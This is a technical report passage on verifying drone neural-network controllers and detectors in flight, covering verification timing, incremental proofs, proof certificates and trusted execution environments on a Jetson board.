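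Converting the whole network to 8-bit integers goes further, because integer addition gives the same result in any order, provided that the totals never exceed the largest number the processor can hold. If the designers also fix how the network rounds when it scales numbers back to 8 bits, every board that follows those rules will give identical answers. An investigator could then rerun a logged decision on a desktop computer and expect exactly the same result. The number of possible inputs is also finite, so Tarski's question no longer matters, although there are far too many inputs to try when each contains 1.2 million values.

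Rounding to integers makes the proof harder because it is itself a non-linear function, with a small jump at every step. A verifier can follow each jump exactly, which produces an enormous number of cases, or treat rounding as a small error, which loosens its bounds. Either way, it has to check the integer network that the aircraft will run, not just the 32-bit original.

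## Can the proof be repeated on board for each decision or update?

Repeating a proof in service could mean three things. A verifier on the aircraft could check the network's behaviour on inputs close to the current one at every decision. It could prove again that the network meets its specification whenever the weights change. Or the proof could be done on the ground, and the aircraft could check only that its assumptions still hold. A check on one decision must finish in about 30 ms, but a proof about new weights can take hours if the aircraft flies the old network in the meantime.

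### Proving a property at every decision

Published verification times for small control networks are far above 30 ms. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) timed several verifiers on proofs that a controller is stable. Such a proof uses a Lyapunov function *V*, which gives every state of the aircraft a number that is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If this number falls along every possible path, the aircraft must end up at the target, or near it if gusts keep pushing it away.

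The team trained one network to serve as *V* and another as the controller. The slowest part of the proof is showing that *V* always falls, because this involves both networks and the equations of motion. These are the times for that part, using the smallest version of *V*:

| Simulated system | Numbers in its state | dReal (CPU) | The team's program (CPU) | α,β-CROWN (GPU) | The team's program (GPU) |
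|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | about 16 min, in two runs of four | 0.79 s | 4.4 s | 0.71 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | over 4 h | 89 s | failed | 13 s |
| Quadrotor moving in two dimensions | 6 | over 6 h | 1.9 h | failed | 8.4 min |
| Robot arm | 8 | over 12 h | over 12 h | failed | 9.5 h |

All the times come from a desktop computer far more powerful than a Jetson Orin Nano, with an Intel Core i9-13900K processor, 64 GB of memory and an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card. Proving that the quadrotor's *V* is positive took the team's program only 0.79 s on the graphics card and 6.9 s on the main processor, compared with 14 s for α,β-CROWN. But the other part of the proof took 8.4 minutes, about 17,000 times the drone's deadline.

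Each of these proofs covers a range of states, so it already covers the aircraft's next decision. Repeating the proof at every frame would add nothing as long as the network and the equations stay the same.

A check on a particular camera image has to run during flight, because nobody knows the image in advance. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) timed 552 checks of whether small changes to an image could alter its label. The images were handwritten digits and tiny photographs, the verifiers ran on an eight-core server, and the checks were chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard. On a digit classifier with 512 neurons, the verifier α,β-CROWN completed 96 of 112 checks within the limit of 1,000 seconds each, in an average of 19.5 seconds. With 1,024 neurons, it completed 43 of 104, and the average rose to 361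 seconds. Easier checks would take less time, but a drone cannot limit itself to images that are easy to check.

### Why a fast average is not enough

The average of 19.5 seconds cannot include the 16 unanswered questions at the full 1,000 seconds each, because those alone would raise the average above 140 seconds. Meeting a flight deadline requires an upper limit on how long the slowest check takes, which an average does not provide.

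For very small networks, the worst-case verification time can be short enough to be usable. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) describes networks with a single layer of ten ReLU neurons, intended for a space application, on which the verifier Marabou always returns a definite result. Ten neurons allow at most 1,024 on/off combinations. If checking each one took 20 microseconds, checking them all would take 20 ms. With 20 neurons, checking all of the roughly one million combinations would take 21 seconds. A verifier can usually skip most combinations, but there is no guarantee that it can do so for the next image.

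Wei and colleagues prove a limit for their own program, which divides the range of states into boxes and stops once its answer is accurate to within δ. Suppose that *n* numbers describe the state, the range has a volume of 1, and the slope of the function being checked never exceeds 1. The number of boxes is then at most about

(√*n* / δ)*ⁿ*

For δ = 0.01, this gives 20,000 boxes for a pendulum and about 200 trillion for a quadrotor. At a billion boxes a second, the quadrotor proof would take two and a half days. If the function is smooth and its curvature also never exceeds 1, the limit on boxes falls to about (*n*/δ)*ⁿ*ᐟ², or 216 million for the quadrotor. This helps explain why the program beats dReal, which doesn't use slopes or curvature.

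Without a tolerance, there may be no limit on how long a proof takes. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hyperlyve* that checking a Lyapunov function built from ReLUs is co-NP-complete, so no known method can quickly rule out counterexamples in every case. Their program divides the states into regions where the ReLU network is linear, then uses branch and bound to handle the equations of motion in each region. They say this last step has no finite worst-case time. On a 64-core processor, finding and proving a Lyapunov function took 11 seconds for a pendulum with a neural controller and 53 minutes for a two-joint robot arm.

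Researchers have also sped up branch and bound by changing the order of the search. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) prioritizes cases whose bounds miss the specification by a wide margin even after many splits, because these are the most likely to contain a counterexample. This made the verifier up to 25 times faster on images of digits and up to 80 times faster on photographs. Most of the gain comes when a counterexample exists, since the search can stop as soon as it finds one. If the specification holds, the verifier has to rule out every case, whatever the order.

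A verifier can guarantee a fixed running time if it bounds the output once and never splits the problem into subproblems. Computing a range for every neuron takes roughly twice the arithmetic of running the network, or microseconds for an ACAS Xu network and about 60 ms for the Swedish drone's detector. However, the bounds are loose, and *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that verifiers of this kind struggle to prove anything about deep networks. Such a check would meet its deadline on a small controller but would often return "unknown".

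### What the aircraft can do after a timeout

If a check times out, it is still unknown whether the decision is safe. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that, with a limit of 45 seconds per question, 5% of the questions timed out for TaxiNet, a network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position from camera images. At 30 decisions a second, the same rate would mean three timeouts every two seconds, even if the drone had 45 seconds for each check.

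If the aircraft treats "unknown" as safe, the check lets through the hardest inputs, including images on which the network is close to changing its answer. If it treats "unknown" as unsafe, it keeps abandoning good decisions. A quadrotor can hover until the check succeeds on a later frame, whereas a fixed-wing aircraft must keep moving but can circle. Either could switch to a simpler backup controller verified on the ground, provided it can recover from the aircraft's current position and speed. For the Swedish drone, a sensible rule might be to stay on course after a timeout but not start pursuing a new target.

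### A stable answer can be wrong

Even if the verifier finishes in time, it usually proves only that small changes to the pixels of a camera image leave the label the same. Fukuda and colleagues define this property, called local robustness, relative to whatever label the network gave the original image. If the detector has labelled a lorry as a radar vehicle, the verifier may prove that every image within two brightness levels of the original also gets the label "radar vehicle". The proof would be valid, but the drone would still pursue the lorry. Engineers on the ground can catch this error by comparing the label with the correct one, which is not available in flight.

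The proof does rule out one kind of attack. If someone secretly changed each pixel by up to two levels, the proof also covers the original image, so the detector would have given the same label without the tampering. The proof doesn't cover larger changes, such as a pattern painted on the lorry. A failed proof doesn't show that the label is wrong, because small pixel changes can also alter a correct label.

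### Proving the specification again after an update

New weights invalidate the old proof, but there is much more time to verify an update than a single decision. A ground station that retrains the detector can run the verifier before it sends out the weights, so only training that continues on the aircraft would need a proof on board.

Incremental verification saves time by starting from the earlier search. Take the earlier network, *y* = ReLU(*x*) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 0.5), whose output must never exceed 0.6, and suppose an update multiplies the first ReLU by 1.1. A verifier starting from scratch would bound the output over the whole range of *x*, get 0.825, split at *x* = 0 and then bound both halves. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes one that keeps the old search tree and begins with the pieces at the ends of its branches. Here it would start with the two halves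 and get bounds of 0 and 0.55. Both are below 0.6, so the proof takes two bound calculations instead of three. If either bound had been too high, the verifier would have split that half again, so the result is as reliable as a fresh proof.

Skipping the earlier steps can save at most about half the work, because a tree with a million end pieces has 999,999 splits above them. Any larger saving has to come from improving the tree. The 2023 method does this by measuring how much each split helped in the old proof and using the results to adjust the tree and choose new splits.

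The measured savings are modest. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reports proofs up to 1.9 times faster when a verifier keeps a record of the combinations of active and inactive neurons it has already ruled out. That result is for a series of related questions about one network with fixed weights, and changing the weights could make those combinations possible again. *MUC-G4* (2025) deals with networks that engineers have pruned or converted to lower numerical precision, and points out that earlier methods assume the old sequence of case splits will still suit the new network.

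Even if it ran ten times faster, the quadrotor's stability proof would take about 50 seconds on the desktop graphics card. That is far too slow for a single frame but acceptable for an update.

Another option is to prove the specification for many possible updates in advance. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) replaces each weight with a range and verifies the network for every combination of weights within those ranges. In the small example, if the multipliers 1 and 2 may each vary by 5%, the output is at most 1.05 × 0.5 = 0.525, so the specification still holds. The aircraft then only has to check that each new weight lies within its range, which takes one comparison per weight. Wider ranges give looser bounds, so the method suits small adjustments better than full retraining. If an update changes only the last layer, the verifier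 can also reuse the bounds it calculated for the earlier layers.

### Sending the proof along with the weights

An aircraft that receives new weights could check a proof made on the ground instead of searching for its own. A proof certificate records a completed proof in a form that a small, separate program can check. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), the certificate for a ReLU network contains the verifier's search tree and, for each subproblem at the end of a branch, a list of multipliers that shows that it has no counterexample.

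In the original small network, take the piece where *x* is positive, and let *f* be the output of the second ReLU. Then *y* = *x* − 2*f*. A ReLU's output is never below its input or below zero, so

*f* ≥ *x* − 0.5 and *f* ≥ 0

Adding these inequalities gives 2*f* ≥ *x* − 0.5, which means *y* ≤ 0.5. A counterexample would need *y* to be above 0.6, so there is none. The verifier had to find the multiplier for each inequality, which here is 1, but a checker only has to multiply and add.

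In general, the verifier writes the network's linear equations as *Av* = 0, where each variable *vᵢ* lies between *lᵢ* and *uᵢ*. The multipliers combine the equations into a single one, *c*₁*v*₁ + *c*₂*v*₂ + … = 0. If the largest value that the left side can reach is negative, the equation has no solution:

Σ (*cᵢuᵢ* where *cᵢ* > 0) + Σ (*cᵢlᵢ* where *cᵢ* < 0) < 0

A result known as the Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the equations and limits contradict each other. To replay the proof, the checker does the following:

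1. It reads the network and the specification and starts at the top of the tree.
2. At every split, it confirms that the two branches cover both the active and the inactive case of the neuron.
3. It checks any extra limits that the verifier deduced on the way, such as "if this ReLU's output is at most 5, so is its input".
4. At every end piece, it combines the equations and confirms the contradiction.

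Checking one list of multipliers takes time proportional to the number of non-zero entries in *A*, according to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025). The difficulty is the number of lists. An ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs and five outputs has 605 equations in this format, so a full list of eight-byte multipliers is 4.8 kB. A tree with 10,000 end pieces would need 48 MB and one with a million would need 4.8 GB, not counting the deduced limits, each of which has its own list. The checker can work through the tree one piece at a time without holding it all in memory, but sending even 48 MB over the default telemetry radio would take an hour and 40 minutes.

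*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) warns that certificates can grow exponentially with the number of neurons and that producing them takes a lot of memory even for small networks. It proposes proving the specification for a simplified network whose possible outputs include all those of the original, and proving that the simplification is valid. Probably no method can keep every certificate short. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains that if every true specification had a reasonably short certificate, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists doubt.

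Certificates can still be much shorter than the ones verifiers first produce. Isac and colleagues noticed that verifiers store many deduced limits that the final proof never uses. Their program works backwards from each contradiction and deletes the limits that the contradiction doesn't depend on. Across several sets of test questions, this cut the average certificate size by 37% to 82% and the checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

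The proof checker also has to be correct. Marabou's own checker uses rounded arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), so it could in principle accept a faulty proof. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement and proves its core correct with Imandra, a system for writing and checking mathematical proofs. *TorchLean* (2026) takes a similar approach in Lean, another such system. It treats outside verifiers as untrusted and checks the bounds they export, but its developers have not finished rebuilding α,β-CROWN's branch and bound in Lean.

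### Checking only the path ahead

If the network hasn't changed, the aircraft may only need to check that the assumptions of the proof done on the ground still hold. With a proven Lyapunov function *V*, part of this check takes very little computation. Wei and colleagues show that if *V* starts below a certain threshold, it stays below it as long as disturbances remain within a stated limit. The aircraft can run the small network that computes *V* on its current state and compare the result with the threshold. Checking the disturbances is harder, because the aircraft has to estimate the wind from the difference between its expected and actual motion.

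Sometimes there is no complete ground proof because the verifier ran out of time. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) verify only the part of the problem that the aircraft is about to meet. A neural certificate is a network that serves as evidence of safety, and it differs from a proof certificate. Theirs is a barrier function *B*, which must be at least zero at every starting state and negative at every unsafe state. If the system can never move from a state where *B* is zero to one where it is negative, it never becomes unsafe.

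Proving this for every state is expensive. With 100 grid points for each of six numbers, a simple method would have to check a trillion points, whereas a single path might need only about 100. At each step, the team's program does the following:

1. It reads the current state and encloses every state that the system could reach within a set time. For this it needs the limits on the controller's commands, but not the controller itself.
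2. If the enclosure contains no unsafe state, it waits for the next step.
3. Otherwise, it searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where *B* is zero.
4. It finds the region around that point in which the same ReLUs are active. *B* is linear there, so the program can check the barrier condition by solving a set of linear inequalities.
5. It repeats the check in neighbouring regions, where one ReLU has switched, as long as they overlap the enclosure.
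6. If any region fails, it triggers a fail-safe, such as a backup controller.

The team tested this on a simulated satellite approaching another, with commands every 100 ms. A conventional verifier took 50 seconds to verify a barrier function with two layers of eight neurons and 253 seconds for one with four layers. It reached no answer within two hours for eight layers of 16 neurons, and found a counterexample for 16 layers of 16 in six seconds. The in-flight program found faults in both of these larger functions. Its average time per step stayed below 16 ms for every network, even when looking 20 seconds ahead.

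The number of alarms depends heavily on how far ahead the program checks. For the largest network, it raised the alarm in 5 of 323 simulated approaches when it checked four seconds ahead, and in 181 when it checked 20 seconds ahead. Some of these alarms would be unnecessary in a real flight, because the enclosure contains states that the satellite never reaches. But the program must check far enough ahead for the fail-safe to work. A drone that flies at 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² needs four seconds to stop, which is 120 decisions at 30 per second.

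A positive result guarantees only that the barrier condition holds for the period ahead, whereas a complete ground proof covers the whole flight. The guarantee also depends on every check finishing before the next observation. Henzinger and colleagues report only average check times, do not name the computer they used, and say that checks may take longer near the edge of the safe region, where an aircraft most needs them. If the satellite is already close to that edge, the fail-safe may come too late.

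A check averaging 16 ms would fit between two of the Swedish drone's frames if it ran on a separate processor, but not into the 3 ms the detector leaves free. The satellite's equations of motion were also linear, and a drone in gusty wind would need a wider enclosure with more regions to check. The method might keep such a drone out of a forbidden area, because engineers can describe the area by its coordinates, but it cannot be used to check whether the vehicle the drone is pursuing is a lorry.

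## Can a trusted execution environment on the aircraft run the check?

If the check runs under Linux on the mission computer, an intruder who controls the operating system can switch it off, loosen its limits or change a "stop" to a "go" before the result reaches the flight controller. A trusted execution environment (TEE) would protect the check from this intruder. But a TEE usually has too little memory for a large program, and on most systems Linux still controls when the protected code runs.

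### Two worlds on one processor

Most small drones' mission computers have Arm processors, whose usual TEE is TrustZone. TrustZone divides the processor into a normal world and a secure world, as *FlexServe* (2026) explains. Linux, the camera software and the detector run in the normal world. The secure world has its own small operating system, which runs programs called trusted applications.

Both worlds use the same processor cores. To switch worlds, a core executes a special instruction that hands control to a monitor program, the most privileged software on the chip. While a core is in the normal world, the hardware blocks it from accessing secure memory and any device that belongs to the secure world, such as a serial port. The restriction is one-way, so secure-world software can read Linux's memory.

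The Swedish drone's board, the Jetson Orin Nano, can run OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for the secure world, according to NVIDIA's documentation page *OP-TEE*. Drone makers already use TEEs, and *Escorting the confidentiality and integrity of UAVs* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) names DJI and Qualcomm as examples. But Habeeb and Chen (2026) observe in *Ringmaster* that drones, cars and similar machines in service seem to use their TEEs largely for secure boot and cryptography, not for decisions that must meet a deadline.

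### What attestation shows

Secure boot ensures that the board starts only with correctly signed software. The chip contains a small program that nobody can change after manufacture, along with a fingerprint of the maker's public key. When the power comes on, this program checks the signature on the next piece of software before running it, and each piece does the same for the one after. If someone has altered a piece, its signature no longer matches and the start-up stops. Secure boot does not detect an intruder who breaks into Linux after start-up, because the break-in leaves all the signatures intact.

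Attestation lets somebody else confirm which software the board has loaded:

1. The ground station sends the aircraft a random number.
2. The secure world computes a hash of the loaded code.
3. It signs the hash and the random number with a private key that never leaves the secure world.
4. The ground station checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved code.

The random number prevents an intruder from reusing an old statement. In *Privaros* (2020), a system for delivery drones, the statement also includes a log of the applications that the drone has started. Intel's SGX, a TEE for desktop and server processors, works similarly. *Confidential Attestation* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2020) describes how SGX protects a region of memory called an enclave and signs a measurement of the code inside, with a chain of trust that leads back to a key owned by Intel.

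Attestation verifies the software on the device but not what the device later computes with it. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this with a proof of execution, a signed statement that a particular function ran from start to finish and gave a particular output. The function reads the camera and immediately runs the network, so other software cannot replace the image before the network processes it. The signature covers the code, the identity of the network, a counter that prevents reuse of the proof, and the output.

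The test used a microcontroller board with 64 KB of secure memory. The image classifier took up 76 KB, so it stayed in ordinary memory. The secure world keeps that memory locked except while the function runs. Locking and unlocking added 0.83 ms to a run of 1.16 s, and signing the result took another 230 ms. Keeping the classifier in ordinary memory limited the trusted code to about 1,500 lines, compared with about 35,000 if the whole neural network library had moved into the secure world.

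The method depends on disabling interrupts while the function runs, so that nothing else can access the unlocked memory. The function takes more than a second, and the chip can do nothing else during that time. A flight controller that corrects its motors hundreds of times a second could not stop for that long, so a drone would need a separate chip to run the function.

If the approved detector labels a lorry as a radar vehicle, a perfect proof of execution certifies that the approved detector did exactly that.

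### Getting processor time

Real-time engineers describe a task by its worst-case execution time, period and deadline, as *Protecting Actuators in Safety-Critical IoT Systems from Control Spoofing Attacks* (2019) sets out. A check on each of the Swedish drone's frames would have a period of 33 ms. If it used all 3 ms that the detector leaves free, it would need 9% of one core. The secure world has to get that time whatever Linux does.

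Ordinary TEEs do not guarantee that a program will finish on time, or at all, because their designers set out to keep data secret and code unaltered. According to Habeeb and Chen, TEEs that offer protected programs a full range of services leave scheduling to the untrusted operating system. The operating system can delay a program by handling its requests slowly, or end it before it produces an answer, even though the program's memory stays secret and unaltered.

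An intruder can also slow the whole processor, as Wang, Li and colleagues showed in *Demo* (2023). In a simulation based on recorded drone flights, they halved the processor's speed while the drone was working out its position. With OP-TEE as the only protection, the drone strayed more than 3 m from its course at one stage, enough to hit machinery in the factory where the flights were recorded. Their system, RT-TEE, blocked the speed change while critical tasks were running, and the error stayed small.

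RT-TEE needs hardware that controls which software can reach which device, a timer that interrupts Linux and returns control to the secure world, and a clock that Linux cannot change. A trusted scheduler divides processor time between the secure world and Linux. A second, less trusted scheduler arranges Linux's own tasks within Linux's share, so that this scheduler's complicated code stays outside the secure world. RT-TEE also limits how long an ordinary task may occupy a shared device. It replays recorded messages from device drivers instead of moving whole drivers into the secure world. RT-TEE has flown on a real quadcopter and in simulation.

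Even without an intruder, a general-purpose TEE can be too slow for flight control. OP-TEE sets up a fresh environment for each request and makes a request wait if the trusted application is busy. In *MiniTEE* (2020), Liu, Guan and colleagues measured the worst-case response time of a control task on their test system as 1.6 ms without OP-TEE and 20 ms with it. Their lightweight replacement reduced it to about 2.5 ms.

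Cheap flight controllers often lack TrustZone. Lu, Xi and colleagues (2025) built FC-TEE for such boards and tested it on a real quadrotor. It relies on the memory protection unit, a simpler circuit that limits which parts of memory a program can use. It separates privileged flight-control tasks from common ones and schedules both by priority. *FC-TEE* reports an average additional overhead of 2.7% "compared with existing UAV protection solutions", and names RT-TEE and an older system, MINION, but it is unclear what the baseline is. If it is unprotected flight software, a 1 ms control task would take 1.027 ms. If it is RT-TEE, the task would take 2.7% longer than it already does under RT-TEE. Either overhead is small, but FC-TEE protects only the flight controller's own tasks, not a detector on another computer.

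Habeeb and Chen's Ringmaster comes closest to what a check on the mission computer would need. Protected programs often need files and network connections, which only Linux provides. Under Ringmaster, a program puts its request in a queue in shared memory, keeps running, and checks for the result later. If Linux never responds, the program can still read its sensors and send commands, because the secure world controls those devices and has its own timer and scheduler.

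The team built a quadcopter with a CubePilot Orange flight controller and a Raspberry Pi 4B as its mission computer. Without protection, any program on the Pi could crash the aircraft by sending it a command to shut off its motors. In another test, the drone had to avoid an obstacle that its laser scanner detected only late in the flight. When the team killed the unprotected path planner, the drone failed. When Ringmaster protected the planner, the scanner and the link to the flight controller, the team could not make the drone fail, even by crashing Linux.

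Protected programs read and wrote files at most 3% more slowly than ordinary ones, and network speed did not change. Individual requests to Linux took between 1.17 and 3.53 times as long on average, though the delays were only millionths of a second. The trusted operating system has about 28,000 lines of code, compared with nearly 40 million in Linux. One weakness of the Pi 4B board is that it lacks the circuit that keeps the normal world out of secure memory, so the team had to build that barrier with another processor feature.

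The planner in these flights was conventional software. Habeeb and Chen suggest that a computer-vision program could run under Linux and send only high-level objectives to the protected part. They do not address attacks that slow a protected program by flooding the shared memory with traffic. On a Jetson Orin Nano, the graphics processor and the main processor share memory, so a busy detector could slow the check even without an attack. Engineers would have to measure the check's longest running time with the detector at full load.

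Reserving a slot also doesn't reduce the computation a long proof needs. α,β-CROWN averaged 19.5 seconds on a small digit classifier. At 3 ms per frame, that work would take 6,500 frames, or more than three and a half minutes, even if the drone's processor were as fast as the server in that test.

### Running the network inside

Putting the detector itself in the secure world would protect the decision as well as the check, but memory is one obstacle. According to NVIDIA, the Orin Nano sets aside special regions of memory when it starts, and neither Linux nor programs on the graphics processor can use them. Giving the secure world more memory this way leaves less for the ordinary software.

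Posts on NVIDIA's developer forum give sizes for related boards. In *What are the maximal heap size and stack size for Trusted Applications*, DaneLLL posted a setting of 16 MB for the Jetson AGX Xavier in 2022. A reply to somnus2021 in *Does OP-TEE on Jetson Thor support hardware-accelerated encryption and decryption?* gives 80 MB as the default on the newer Jetson Thor. These sizes can be changed. In *Increase the size of the TZDRAM on TX2*, a user describes enlarging an older Jetson's secure memory to 256 MiB by rebuilding its secure-world software.

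The Swedish drone's detector takes up 10.7 MB, and one 640 by 640 colour image in 32-bit numbers takes up 4.9 MB. Together they would fit in a secure memory of 80 MB, but they would nearly fill one of 16 MB before the network had stored any intermediate results.

A language model that chooses mission actions needs far more secure memory. That memory has to be in one unbroken block or a few of them, and *FlexServe* gives eight as a typical maximum. *TZ-LLM* (2025) measured up to 4.2 s to clear such memory while Linux was running, for a model with 8 GB of parameters, and 11.6 s in all before the model could start. The Swedish drone would fly about 230 m in those 11.6 s. Keeping the memory reserved avoids the wait but leaves less for other software. When *FlexServe* reserved 8 GB, a database on the same device handled 43% fewer transactions. An Orin Nano has at most 8 GB in total, so it could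 not reserve that much and still run other software.

The larger drawback is lower speed, because trusted applications normally run on the main processor while the detector uses the graphics processor. In *TEE-X*, Wilson, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026) measured the speed on a Jetson AGX Xavier with OP-TEE, using a vision transformer that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They tried to speed it up with instructions that handle four numbers at once and with a compressed version of the network that has smaller tables of weights.

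| Where and how the network ran | Correct labels | Time per image | Flight at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the TEE, unmodified | 97.29% | 4.43 s | 89 m |
| In the TEE, with faster instructions | 97.29% | 1.80 s | 36 m |
| In the TEE, compressed | 96.48% | 1.77 s | 35 m |
| In the TEE, with both | 96.48% | 1.08 s | 22 m |
| On the graphics processor | 97.29% | 1.02 s | 20 m |

The team presents the version with both changes as equal to the graphics processor. But the graphics processor's 1.02 s is surprisingly slow for a network of this size, and a better-tuned program would probably take a small fraction of that time. The drone's 30 ms deadline is a more useful comparison, and even the fastest version in the TEE takes 36 times that long. The Swedish detector needs roughly as much arithmetic per image as this transformer, so 1.8 s per frame is a reasonable guess for an uncompressed version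 on one similar core. Six cores working perfectly in parallel would still need 0.3 s.

As with conversion to 8-bit numbers, engineers would have to repeat any test or proof on the compressed network. On a harder set of photographs with 1,000 classes, compression lowered accuracy from 79.7% to 76.4%.

Some designs still use the graphics processor and protect only part of the work. A common one runs a few layers in the TEE and the rest outside, which hides enough of the weights to make the network hard to copy. It does little to protect the decision, because an intruder who alters the results of the outside layers also alters the final label. Kiri and colleagues compare four earlier TrustZone systems and find that none of them lets an outsider confirm that a result is authentic. Moving between the TEE and the outside also takes time. In *MiniTEE*, a round trip took about 0.11 ms on a slow processor,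 so 100 round trips, one per layer, would add about 11 ms.

*Amulet* (2025) disguises the weights instead, so the whole network can run on an untrusted graphics processor. This takes 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as running the undisguised network there. For the Swedish detector, 30 ms would become 84 to 144 ms. Hiding the weights does not by itself prove that the graphics processor performed the calculation it was given.

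Arm's newer Confidential Computing Architecture may ease the memory problem by adding isolated areas called realms, each of which can hold a whole virtual machine. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) reports an overhead of 17% to 22% for running an inference service in a realm, but 44% to 100% for reading the input. The Orin Nano's processor is from an older generation and does not have realms.

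The camera remains a problem. In the design by Wilson and colleagues, an ordinary Linux program passes the image to the trusted application through shared memory. An intruder in Linux could substitute a recorded image, and the TEE would then run its computation correctly on the wrong image. Preventing this requires protecting the camera's driver as well as the network. Kiri and colleagues did so on their microcontroller by putting the driver for a simple serial camera into the same locked function as the network, outside the secure world. A high-speed camera on a Jetson depends on much more software, and protecting that software would add to the trusted code.

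### Why model checking runs out of memory

A check can need more memory than the secure environment has even if it doesn't run a neural network, and model checking is the clearest example. The simplest kind of model checker starts from the initial state, works out every state that can follow it, then every state that can follow those, and so on, testing each one against the property. It has to store the states it has already visited, because otherwise it could revisit the same ones forever.

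Take a made-up description of the Swedish drone's switching logic. It has 8 flight modes (3 bits), 16 battery levels (4 bits), 32 levels of detection confidence (5 bits), 256 heights (8 bits) and 1,024 distances to the target (10 bits). The detector appears only as a confidence level that can take any value at any moment, so a proof would hold however badly the detector behaved. The description has 30 bits in total. If every combination can occur, there are 2³⁰ states, or about 1.07 billion. At 8 bytes a state, storing them takes

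2³⁰ × 8 = 2³³ bytes = 8 GiB

which is the entire memory of the drone's board. A secure memory of 128 MiB, or 2²⁷ bytes, holds only 2²⁴ states, about 16.8 million. Researchers call this growth state explosion, because each additional yes-or-no variable can double the number of states.

| Memory | Size | States at 8 bytes each | Independent bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure memory, Jetson AGX Xavier (2022 setting) | 16 MiB | 2.1 million | 21 |
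| Secure memory, Jetson Thor (default) | 80 MiB | 10.5 million | 23 |
| Early Intel SGX | 128 MiB | 16.8 million | 24 |
| Secure memory, Jetson TX2 (enlarged by a user) | 256 MiB | 33.6 million | 25 |
| All the memory of an 8 GB Orin Nano | 8 GiB | 1.07 billion | 30 |

Increasing the memory from 16 to 256 MiB makes room for only four more bits. The 128 MB limit applied to early versions of SGX, and programs could use about 96 MB of that, according to Liu and colleagues. An enclave could exceed the limit by moving data in and out of ordinary memory, but this made it much slower. Later server processors raised the limit substantially. We can't infer much from either figure about a drone with an Arm processor, where the amount of secure memory depends on how the board is configured.

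The 8 bytes are not fixed either. A program can number all possible states and keep a table with one bit for each, marking those it has visited. For 30 bits of state, the table takes 2³⁰ bits, or 128 MiB. Ten more bits would raise that to 128 GiB.

Symbolic model checking uses formulas to describe whole sets of states instead of listing each state. One common form is the binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions in which identical parts are merged. Suppose the state consists of two 15-bit numbers, the drone's height and its target height. The two are equal in 32,768 states. A diagram describing those states needs only 45 questions if it takes the first bit of each number, then the second bit of each and so on, but about 98,000 if it takes all the bits of one number before the other. For some calculations, such as multiplying two numbers, no order keeps the diagram small.

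No format can store every set of states compactly. There are 2 to the power of 2³⁰ different sets of 30-bit states, so any format needs at least 2³⁰ bits to describe some of them. That is 128 MiB, the same size as the plain table. Symbolic methods succeed because the sets in real designs are often regular, but a designer cannot rely on that regularity.

Bounded model checking saves memory by looking only a fixed number of steps ahead. It asks a solver for a sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, … *sₖ* that satisfies

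Start(*s*₀) and Step(*s*₀, *s*₁) and … and Step(*sₖ*₋₁, *sₖ*) and [Bad(*s*₀) or … or Bad(*sₖ*)]

With 30 bits and 100 steps, this takes about 3,000 yes-or-no variables, plus some for the rules, far fewer than the billion states. Any solution is a sequence of events that leads to the fault. If there is none, the drone is safe for 100 steps, or 3.3 seconds at 30 decisions a second, but the check would miss a fault that takes 101 steps to develop. The solver may also take a very long time and store a lot of intermediate reasoning.

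In theory, a program can always save memory by running longer. For example, it can check whether the drone can get from one state to another in up to 2³⁰ steps by trying every state as the halfway point and then checking each half in the same way. The program only has to remember 30 halfway points at a time, which takes less than a kilobyte, but the number of attempts could have about 280 digits.

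The memory a neural network verifier needs grows with the size of the network. For an ACAS Xu network, the verifier stores two bounds for each of 300 neurons, or 2.4 kB per case. If it finishes one branch of the search before starting another, it holds at most about 300 cases at once, which takes less than 1 MB, so the obstacle is time. In the Swedish detector, the first layer alone has 1.6 million neurons, and their bounds would take 13 MB for a single case. The verifier's own code also needs space. Z3, a widely used theorem prover, is a 26 MB file according to Liu and colleagues, which is more than the 16 MB setting on the AGX Xavier.

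All these limits are inferred from the sizes of memories and data, not measured by running a model checker or network verifier in an aircraft's TEE. A program designed to run there might do better. But there is little reason to build one for the switching logic, because the logic doesn't change during a flight. A computer on the ground with hundreds of gigabytes of memory can check it once for all later flights.

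### Searching on the ground and checking on board

The practical solution is to run the search outside the TEE, where memory is plentiful, and put only a small checker inside. Liu and colleagues built such a system for SGX to confirm that a secret program obeys certain security rules, such as never writing outside its own memory, without showing the program to anyone. A full proof could be 1,000 times larger than the program, and checking it would have required complicated software inside the enclave.

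A compiler outside the enclave does the complex work. It analyses the program, inserts a small safety test before each risky operation and lists every place to which the program can jump. The checker inside the enclave reads the finished program and does not run it if any tests are missing. Nobody has to trust the compiler, because the checker would catch its mistakes. The checker has 2,000 lines of code and takes up 1.9 MB with its libraries. The inserted tests slow programs by about 20% on average with all the rules switched on.

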